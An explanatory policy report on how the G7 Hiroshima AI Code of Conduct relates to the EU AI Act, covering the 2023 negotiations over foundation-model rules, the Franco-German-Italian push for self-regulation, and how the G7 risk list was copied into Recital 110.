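# The G7 Hiroshima AI Code of Conduct and the EU AI Act

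## The two instruments and what the Commission endorsed in 2023

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima Code) is a voluntary list of eleven actions for developers of the most capable AI systems. The Group of Seven (G7) published it on 30 October 2023. The G7 is a forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union (EU) also takes part. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it.

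The G7 code and the EU AI Act partly overlap, and the Commission was working on both in the autumn of 2023. It described the code as a complement to the Act. Others saw it as an interim measure until the Act applied, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct of this kind instead of binding rules for the models underneath most AI products. The right description depends first on what each instrument is and what the Commission approved.

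### The Hiroshima Code

G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Japan. That September, the G7 digital ministers (2023) published ten candidate principles for developers and agreed to base a code of conduct on them. They left each jurisdiction free to choose its own approach, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments". By October the draft had an eleventh principle, on the data that goes into a system. The finished code has one action for each principle.

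The code is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) and generative AI. The G7 set no threshold of size or capability for "most advanced". Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. In shortened form, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains these actions:

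1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the whole life of a system, with internal and independent external testing.
2. After release, find and fix vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
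5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance, risk management and privacy.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, use watermarks or similar techniques so that users can identify AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education.
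10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Take appropriate measures on input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most actions come with a page or less of detail. Action 1 lists specific dangers, and similar ones later appeared in EU law. The strength of the wording varies. Organisations "commit" to devote attention to the listed dangers during testing, whereas on copyright they "are encouraged" to put appropriate safeguards in place. All of the guidance is voluntary. Organisations should apply it in proportion to the risk, and jurisdictions may implement it in their own ways. The G7 promised monitoring tools but had none ready. A reporting framework run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, did not follow until February 2025, according to the timeline in *News & Updates* (2025) from Japan's Ministry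 of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Action 11 ends with the statement that organisations should also comply with applicable legal frameworks. The G7 thus wrote the code assuming that law would apply alongside it.

### The AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned a few practices, applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, required disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and left the rest largely unregulated. Foundation models fit this design badly because they have no single use, and how to regulate them dominated the last months of negotiation.

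An EU law of this type needs the agreement of the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They work out a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Council was negotiating from a position it had adopted in December 2022 and revised in July 2023 (Council of the EU, 2023). The Parliament had settled its position in June 2023. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Parliament's version introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text, with duties for all such models whatever their risk category.

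Just before the trilogue of 24 October, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, named three remaining obstacles in an interview: foundation models, governance, and the law enforcement exemptions that member states wanted from the bans (Fleming-Jones, 2023, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). At the meeting, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk uses and on a general direction for the most powerful foundation models, according to *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A tiered system, with stricter duties for some models, seemed within reach. The next round was due on 6 December.

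When the G7 published its code on 30 October, the EU had no agreed rules for the models the code covers. The Commission called the code a complement to provisions that were still unfinished.

The AI Act negotiations nearly failed. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy objected to the Parliament's approach, and a tiered compromise broke the deadlock (Hogan Lovells, *The AI Act is coming*). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. Member states approved the technical details on 2 February 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*). The Parliament voted in March, and the Council gave its final approval in May.

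The final law sets two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Article 53 requires providers of all such models to keep technical documentation that the authorities can request, give information to companies that build on the model, maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is subject to the higher level of duties.

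Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2025. Much of this resembles actions 1, 4 and 6 of the Hiroshima Code, but unlike the Code, the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that neglects its duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

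### The survey of October 2023

The Commission asked for outside views before the G7 leaders adopted anything. Its vice-president Věra Jourová and a Japanese minister announced a consultation in Kyoto during her visit on 8 and 9 October. EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023) presents it as a consultation on the code of conduct. The online survey that opened on 13 October covered only the eleven draft principles, from which the G7 still had to write the code. Respondents had one week to reply.

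The published reply of EY (2023), the professional services firm, reproduces the questionnaire. Respondents rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 5, chose which kinds of organisation the principles should cover, and chose whether monitoring should be done by an international body, by national bodies, through self-assessment or not at all. They could also propose changes. The Commission explained in the introduction that the results would inform the EU's position in the G7 talks, and that the principles would have "no impact" on the AI Act proposal or the negotiations about it.

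The Commission later wrote that the survey had "informed" the principles, and the final text does differ from the draft. Principle 7, on watermarking, gained a reservation about technical feasibility that was not in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023). Principle 11 originally asked for "data input controls and audits", but the final heading has "measures and protections" instead and does not mention audits. The text under that heading is also weaker. The draft said organisations "should commit" to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material, particularly before and during training, while the code only encourages them to adopt such safeguards.

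These edits all favour developers, but the evidence does not show that industry replies led to them. The Commission attributed none of the edits to the survey, and the G7 governments were still negotiating the text themselves. EY had asked for definitions of terms such as "advanced AI system" and "audit", and for independent certification for some higher-risk uses. The G7 added no certification scheme and kept its loose description of advanced systems.

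### The endorsement of 30 October

In their brief *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders "welcome" the principles and the code and call on developers to commit to applying the code. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was among those who subscribed to the statement.

The same day, the European Commission (2023) wrote in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* that the principles and the code would "complement, at international level" the binding rules then under negotiation, and that the G7 commitments were consistent with those rules. Von der Leyen went further than the leaders' statement and called on AI developers to "sign and implement" the code "as soon as possible". The Commission promised to announce the first signatories in the near future.

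There seems to have been no document for developers to sign. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), a news report from the day of publication, notes that no list of signatories was available. A month later, on 1 December, the G7 ministers (2023) were still planning a website that would name the organisations committed to the code. They thanked those that had "given statements" of support. So some organisations had backed the code publicly, each in its own words, without a common form or register.

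Public sign-up by companies was slow. In March 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged the code's eleven items too vague for developers to subscribe to without further specification. In its paper *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, CSIS also hoped that a substantial number of companies would sign up publicly by the end of that year. When Japan launched a group of supporting countries in May 2024, Digital Watch reported in *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* that a list of committed organisations would follow after 2024. The official *Supporters* page (2025) of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications covers the supporting countries and the members of a "partners' community", which is not a list of companies that have signed the code.

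### The member states' part

Von der Leyen heads the Commission, and her support alone does not commit the EU's 27 member states. France, Germany and Italy have their own seats in the G7. The other 24 are represented there only through the EU. At the Hiroshima summit, von der Leyen and Charles Michel represented the EU. Michel was then president of the European Council, where the national leaders meet.

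The Commission informed the member states' ambassadors in Brussels about the G7 principles during their meetings of 18 to 23 October. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) lists the item under "any other business" and records that the ambassadors "took note" of the information, which involves no vote or approval. During the same round of meetings, they prepared the coming trilogue on the AI Act as a regular agenda item.

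Around the same time, the EU sought to endorse the communiqué of the United Kingdom's upcoming AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park through a more formal procedure. The communiqué was no more binding than the Hiroshima Code. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023) for 25 and 27 October shows that the ambassadors sent it to a written vote. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2023), all delegations had voted in favour by 17:00 on 30 October, the day the G7 published its code.

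Such votes follow from a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Case C-660/13, that the Commission may not sign a non-binding agreement with a foreign state on the EU's behalf without the Council's prior approval. The institutions then agreed on a procedure, which they used again for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the Commission showed the drafts to the member states, revised them after written comments, and asked for permission to sign.

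The ambassadors' record for 25 and 27 October has no item on the G7 code. The ambassadors may have approved it at another time or in another way, or the Commission may have thought that "welcoming" a text in a leaders' statement did not require permission. Going by these records, member states without a G7 seat received information about the principles but had no formal vote on them, although they did vote on the Bletchley communiqué.

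### What "complement" meant

The Commission described the code as complementing the AI Act three times in October 2023, with the same meaning each time. In the survey, it contrasted global commitments with the "more comprehensive" AI Act, "which will apply in the EU". Its press release of 13 October, preserved in EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*, said the code would complement the binding rules "at a global level", and its release of 30 October said the same. The code would be voluntary and apply to developers of advanced systems worldwide, while the Act would bind anyone who places AI on the EU market and cover much more than advanced systems.

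In this sense, one instrument complements another when both apply on their own terms and neither changes the other's legal effect. The survey's "no impact" sentence expresses the second condition. A bridge, by contrast, loses its purpose once the permanent rules arrive, and a substitute makes those rules unnecessary. The code does contain a phrase that suggests a bridge, since the G7 asked organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring" rules, but the Commission did not repeat that phrase in its press release.

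The Commission's approval was a political endorsement, in which an institution publicly supports a text and urges others to follow it. Legal recognition requires a law, or a decision based on a law, that attaches a consequence to following the text. It might, for instance, create a presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows a recognised standard counts as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. In October 2023 no such law existed for general-purpose models, and a press release cannot create one. Developers therefore broke no EU rule by ignoring the Hiroshima Code, and following every action in it gave them no defence, exemption or presumption to use before a regulator.

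Voluntary texts can still have indirect legal effects. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a later CSIS paper, classes the code as "soft law" and notes that companies may refer to it in private contracts and that it may influence civil liability decisions, for example when a court considers whether a developer took reasonable care. Those effects would come from the contract or from liability law, so a well-regarded industry guideline could have them even if the Commission had never welcomed it.

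## Bridge or substitute: the dispute over binding rules for foundation models

When the Commission called the Hiroshima Code a complement to the AI Act, it assumed that the Act would contain binding rules for the most advanced models. Less than three weeks later, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving out most of those rules and relying instead on codes of conduct, possibly modelled on the G7 principles.

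A voluntary code can be a bridge to binding law or a substitute for it, and the two look the same when the code first appears because there is no binding law yet. Strictly, the only difference is whether a law later replaces the code. But it also matters who checks that developers follow the code and what happens to those that do not. Weak checks and missing penalties are easier to accept for two years than permanently, so the weaker the enforcement, the more depends on the law actually arriving.

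### The code as a bridge

Before the G7 had drafted anything, the Commission wanted a code to cover the period until the AI Act took effect. At the end of May 2023, its executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, told reporters that the Act would take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which was "obviously way too late". She called for a voluntary code within months, while legislators from the EU to Canada and India worked on rules, according to *‘We need to act now’*, a Reuters report in The New Daily.

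Vestager took the idea to a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Sweden. She promised a draft within weeks and hoped to bring in the G7 countries and partners such as India and Indonesia, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, gave the same reason for voluntary codes, saying there is almost always a gap between a new technology and the laws for it. The G7 published its code five months later, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 21 months after that.

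Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Věra Jourová, speaking at the internet governance forum in Kyoto in October 2023, called a code of conduct a strong basis for safety and a "bridge" until regulation was in place. This is compatible with the Commission's description of the code as a "complement", because the code could apply within the EU until the Act is in place and continue alongside it elsewhere.

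The G7 put a looser version of the idea into the code, calling on organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That wording sets no end date, and a governance approach need not be a law. The G7 also described the code as a "living document" that it would review and update, which suits a lasting text better than a stopgap. Under this clause, the code was a bridge in the EU, where a law was close, but could remain in use indefinitely in a country that was not preparing one.

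The G7 left compliance largely to the organisations themselves, encouraging them to set up self-assessment, and attached no consequence to a breach. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote in his submission to the October consultation that, under such a code, people harmed by an AI system would have no regulator to complain to and no court to go to (*ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak 2023). The AI Act would later give people in the EU a right to complain to a supervisory authority about breaches of the Act, so if the code were a bridge to the Act, this gap would be temporary for them.

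A code meant to prepare developers for a law should resemble that law. In *The Illusion of International Consensus*, the lawyers Schildkraut and Millar (2023) write that the EU reportedly wanted the G7 code to track the AI Act's requirements and that the United States resisted. They concluded that, despite the code's general principles, the G7 had no consensus on how to regulate even the most advanced AI. A developer could therefore follow the code and still have much to do to comply with the Act when it took effect.

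### The French-German-Italian paper

The three governments' joint paper was a "non-paper", an informal document for discussion. They circulated it on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Talks had already stalled on 10 November, when the three countries refused stricter rules for foundation models.

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, Italy, France and Germany supported the Act's rules for AI applications but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. For these models, they wanted to build "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". These codes "could follow" the G7 principles and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act. The three governments did not mention the more detailed Hiroshima Code.

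Under Article 69 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Commission and the member states were to encourage codes of conduct through which providers of AI systems outside the high-risk class would voluntarily meet the high-risk requirements. Companies or their associations could write the codes. The same approach would have encouraged makers of foundation models to test their models and reduce risks, without requiring them to.

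The compulsory part was the model card, a document explaining how a model works and what its capabilities and limits are. Each developer would have had to produce one for every foundation model and make it available. As examples of current practice, the governments listed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), intended uses, potential limitations, results of bias studies, and adversarial security tests. This requirement corresponds roughly to action 3 of the Hiroshima Code, on public reporting. The other ten actions would have stayed voluntary.

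An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report a developer's breaches to this body, which should publish suspected violations. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an impact assessment. The governments did not specify how long that period would last.

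Germany, France and Italy also rejected a two-tier regime, but did not give a reason. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that they were concerned that lighter rules for smaller European developers would undermine trust in those companies and lose them customers.

This makes the paper a mixed case. The phrase "in the meantime" and the possible later sanctions suggest a bridge. However, the governments named no law that would replace the codes, and the sanctions they had in mind would have enforced transparency, with no new duty to test models or reduce risks. If nobody acted, the codes would have remained, so the proposal was a substitute by default, with an option to add sanctions later. Because the EU cannot fine companies without a legal basis, adding them would probably have required new legislation, which can take years.

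### The case for the paper and the objections

The governments' main premise was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The same language model can write poems or screen job applicants, which is why the 2021 proposal put strict rules on recruitment. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, added in Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) that Europe should regulate only the uses of AI if it wanted to compete with the world's best.

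Critics replied that somebody would still have to deal with flaws in the model. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, argued that the proposal would shift compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms, public agencies and other users. Shortly after the December agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued on Verfassungsblog (2023) that the model's developer should have the duty to correct errors, because correcting an error once in the model is cheaper than correcting it a thousand times in deployment.

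Industry associations sided with the governments on the principle. Their joint statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), criticised the proposed model rules as a departure from technology-neutral, risk-based regulation. Kutterer disagreed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), arguing that systemic risks are by nature not limited to one use, so duties for the most capable models extend the risk-based approach without abandoning it.

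The three governments had also just endorsed a text that fits badly with their own premise. As G7 members, they had asked developers to look for dangers such as models copying themselves and to protect model weights (the learned parameters) from theft, and both concerns arise before anyone chooses an application.

The complaint about "un-tested norms" was partly right. Kutterer found no common method for defining systemic risk and little experience of assessing it in the technology sector. Large online platforms did not have to submit their first systemic-risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, until August 2023. She also expected a threshold based on computing power to become less useful over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones.

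In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called mandatory transparency and documentation the only proven way for researchers, regulators and civil society to assess AI's effects. The alternative, the Hiroshima Code, was three weeks old at the time, and nobody was monitoring its use. According to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, rejected the choice between innovation and regulation as a "false dichotomy" that technology companies use to avoid binding rules.

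Model cards also seemed unlikely to give enough transparency. Keller and Warso wanted developers to disclose how they trained a model and what data and resources they used, none of which appeared in the governments' examples. A duty to publish test results is weaker than a duty to carry out tests. In a discussion paper quoted by Open Future, the Parliament's negotiators argued that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". They wanted basic transparency from all developers and binding duties on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the AI Act for the Greens in the Parliament, told Brussels Signal that self-regulation did not sufficiently address the concerns these systems raise.

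Bareis went further and wrote that the proposal involved no external check and no sanctioning mechanism. This is somewhat unfair to the three governments, which proposed a body that could check model cards and allowed for later sanctions, though they left both optional.

The delay in sanctions attracted the most scorn. Keller and Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, and a commentary in Euronews (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) said the proposal amounted to "NON-regulation". *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reported a letter in which the science and democracy organisation Atomium warned the three countries' leaders that companies "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns".

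Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, defended the proposal as a balance between opportunities and risks in "a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined". Her argument has some merit, because legislators who set penalties before they understand a technology may punish the wrong things, and bad publicity alone can hurt a company that sells its models to other businesses. But someone must first notice the breach, and outsiders are unlikely to notice that a developer never ran a test.

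### The December 2023 agreement

The paper weakened the Council's support for binding rules. On 21 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the qualified majority of member states needed to regulate foundation models by law was no longer likely. Spain, which held the Council presidency and negotiated for the member states, said at a technical meeting on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside binding duties, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

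Positions were still shifting on 1 December, when Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed the Commission and the Spanish presidency as supporters of a two-tier regime and the Council as divided. A week later, the negotiators agreed on a two-tier regime after about 37 hours of talks. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, called the result "binding but balanced" and contrasted its enforcement with "the many voluntary frameworks around the world" (Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*).

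| Point in dispute | Joint paper, November 2023 | Agreement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One regime for all foundation models | Basic duties for all, stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Compulsory content | Model cards | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; for systemic risk also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Role of codes | Main instrument | A way to show compliance until standards exist |
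| Supervision | A body that could check model cards | An AI Office in the Commission with powers of enforcement |
| Breach | Publicity, with sanctions possible later | Fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |

The three governments thus lost on binding duties and on tiers, but other parts of their position survived in a changed form. The documentation duty is a broader version of the model card, and European standards, which the governments had favoured, have a central place. Codes also survived, and Article 56 of the final Act governs them. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on codes of practice until harmonised standards exist. These codes help providers meet legal duties that apply anyway. Kutterer notes that a provider that does not follow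 an approved code must show the Commission another way of complying.

The final Act even kept part of the delay in sanctions that the joint paper had proposed. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Unlike the joint paper, the Act fixed the date in advance and did not require a further impact assessment.

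Below the systemic-risk threshold, the duties mainly concern transparency and copyright, which is fairly close to what the three countries wanted. Some critics thought this was too little. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Hacker welcomed the deal overall as a sign that the EU could still regulate technology, but on Verfassungsblog he called the lack of a comprehensive safety framework for all foundation models a "glaring omission".

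Germany and France kept pressing for looser rules for the most powerful systems until shortly before the member states' vote on 2 February 2024. Wissing announced Germany's support on 30 January, after his party, the liberal FDP, dropped its objections. France followed after obtaining regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital on copyright, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The definition of models with systemic risk did not change, and the vote was unanimous.

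The Hiroshima Code could now serve as a bridge in the EU because a binding law was on its way. The code remained in place when the Act's duties began to apply. Developers may still follow it, but EU supervision of their models no longer depends on whether they do.

### Renewed pressure in 2025 and 2026

France returned to the threshold in January 2025, when it asked the Commission to update it before the duties took effect that August and called for a "balanced" implementation of the Act, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. A higher threshold would free some developers from the stricter duties, but France assumed in its request that such duties would exist. The threshold was still 10^25 operations when the duties began to apply.

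Two months later the dispute had moved to the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Act lets providers use to show compliance. In a letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators of the Act insisted that providers must "mandatorily assess and mitigate" systemic risks. They asked her to reject any code that did not reflect this. They were concerned that a weak code could undermine the binding duties even with the law unchanged.

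In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus to simplify the Act's implementation. Member states were still revising their position on it in April 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The proposal would amend the Act, whereas the joint paper of 2023 would have kept most duties for foundation models out of it.

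## How the G7 risk list entered EU law

Some of the Hiroshima Code's wording ended up in the AI Act, although the code never replaced binding EU rules for general-purpose AI models. In Action 1 of the code, the G7 asks developers to test their systems and lists seven kinds of risk to which they "commit to devote attention". Most of that list reappears in Recital 110 of the Act, which explains what "systemic risk" means. The recital is part of the preamble, so it guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself.

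### The two lists side by side

Recital 110 opens with broad harms, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. It then lists factors that increase risk, such as a model's autonomy. The last sentence lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified", but does not name any of those approaches. The table compares that sentence, from the European Commission's *Recital 110*, with the G7's published list.

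| Risk | Hiroshima Code, Action 1 | Recital 110 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors, for weapons development, design acquisition" | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development, design acquisition" | No mention of non-state actors |
| Cyber offence | "systems can enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" | No reminder that such capabilities also help defenders |
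| Tool use and physical systems | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same words | No reference to health and safety in this item |
| Self-replication | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same words | None |
| Bias | "harmful bias and discrimination or lead to violation of applicable legal frameworks" | "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" | No mention of breaches of law |
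| Disinformation | "Threats to democratic values and human rights, including the facilitation of disinformation" | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy with threats to democratic values" | Reverse order |
| Chain reaction | "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | Same words | None |
| Control and alignment | Not in the list | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Only in the recital |

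Many of the small changes probably arose because the G7 wrote about "advanced AI systems", whereas Recital 110 concerns models, for which the Act has separate rules. The drafters removed the word "systems" almost everywhere. This broke the grammar of the cyber item, which in the official text now reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

The best evidence of copying is that both texts omit a comma in "design acquisition" and contain the odd phrase "an entire domain activity", presumably meant as "domain of activity". Two groups of officials working independently would hardly make the same two mistakes, though they could easily both worry about self-replicating models. Whoever wrote the recital must have had a copy of the Hiroshima Code, or of a G7 draft with the same mistakes.

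The list seems to have been added in the last days before the political agreement, about five weeks after the G7 published its code. On 28 November 2023, the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a compromise on general-purpose models (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It already contained the phrase "taking into account international approaches", but no list of risks. Kutterer, working from a leaked compromise of 7 December, describes a recital on the international attention to weapons development, cyber warfare, interference with physical systems, and models that replicate or train other models. The exact wording may be later still, because negotiators were aligning the recitals with the articles throughout January 2024 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European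 Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

### Other sources of the recital

The phrase on control and alignment comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU adopted at the AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the recital's exact words, from "potential intentional misuse" to "human intent". The recital's sentence combines at least two texts, so the plural in "international approaches" is accurate.

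The Bletchley Declaration may also have influenced the articles of the Act. It describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This definition was already in the compromise of 28 November. The shared wording is short enough to be a coincidence. If it was borrowed, it has more legal weight than anything in Recital 110, because the definition helps determine which models fall under the stricter duties.

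The opening of the recital seems to come from the EU rather than the G7. It refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes", and the Council of the European Union had used almost the same words in November in a draft recital about the Digital Services Act. Kutterer also sees that law as the model for the two levels of duties, since it puts general duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the largest. The Hiroshima Code asks developers to mitigate "in particular systemic risks", a term the Digital Services Act had already used.

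### The White House list

Most of the G7 list was itself second-hand. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have their most powerful new models tested by people trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
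- cyber capabilities
- system interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems
- self-replication
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Five of the seven items in Action 1 are reworked versions of these. The G7 kept the phrase about lower "barriers to entry" for weapons and the whole cyber item almost word for word, including the reminder about defensive uses. It also borrowed from other parts of the White House document. Both texts call for a "robust insider threat detection program" and suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws. The White House had also announced in its document that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

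The G7 added nuclear risks, non-state actors, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, and breaches of privacy law. It also added two new items, on threats to democratic values and on chain reactions. The G7 text omits a comma, reading "design acquisition" where the American text correctly has "design, acquisition". Recital 110 repeats this error and includes most of the additions, so its drafters took the list from the G7 version and not directly from the American text.

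The recital thus took its list directly from the G7 text, but most of the items originated elsewhere. The G7 text is the earliest of these documents to include the two new items, but even these may have come from the EU. The European Commission wrote that it had "actively worked" with its G7 partners on the code since May 2023. EU officials may have proposed some of the lines that later appeared in EU law, though the wording alone cannot show who wrote them.

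### What the negotiators said

CSIS reported in a March 2024 paper that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act said some sections were "directly inspired" by the Hiroshima Code. US, Japanese and EU officials had also told CSIS that the G7's work was helpful to their own rules.

The CSIS paper calls for some caution because it recommends developing the code further and was funded by the Japanese government, which had launched the Hiroshima process. It also does not name the members of Parliament it cites. Its example of a section inspired by the G7's work is "Article 52", a provisional number. In January 2024, Articles 52a to 52e contained the rules for general-purpose models, and the clause that CSIS quotes is now Article 56(1). That clause only requires the Commission's AI Office to consider international approaches when it helps to draw up codes of practice. Recital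 110 would have been a much stronger example.

In November 2024, Laura Caroli similarly wrote in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Act "itself is inspired by" the Hiroshima Code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli*, she worked for ten years for Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, and co-led the negotiations on the Act at the technical level. Bracy's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations* also describes her as Benifei's lead technical negotiator.

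Taken literally, her statement is too broad, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the G7 published its code. It can only be true of parts that negotiators wrote or changed late, especially the rules for general-purpose models. It may also not be independent of the earlier testimony, because Caroli had by then joined the CSIS centre whose director co-wrote the March paper, and Benifei could have been one of the members interviewed for it. Both accounts come from the Parliament's side, while the leaked compromise with the risk list came from the Spanish presidency. The two accounts make the link more credible, but the shared slips in the text are better evidence for this passage.

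### The duty to consider international approaches

Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose models, "taking into account international approaches". Recital 116 repeats the phrase and adds that the codes should contribute to a "risk taxonomy", a list of systemic risks by type, with their causes.

The AI Office has to consider international approaches, but it may decide not to use them. Neither provision names the Hiroshima Code, and "international approaches" covers many other things, such as technical standards and the work of national AI safety institutes. In the final Act, this duty falls only on the AI Office. In the November 2023 compromise, the phrase was among the duties of providers, who were to "engage with the Commission" on codes of practice that took international approaches into account.

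Some members of the Parliament expected a closer connection. They told CSIS that the Hiroshima Code was the "best available starting point" for the EU's codes of practice.

### The list in the EU Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU Code of Practice, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The EU AI Office's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November and listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies that signed would have had to treat all six as systemic risks and could also have identified others, such as major accidents or large-scale breaches of privacy.

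The final text of July 2025 has only four fixed risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists them as "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter. Signatories whose models fall under the stricter duties must always assess these four. They also list other possible risks, using examples from the appendix, and then determine which are systemic for their model.

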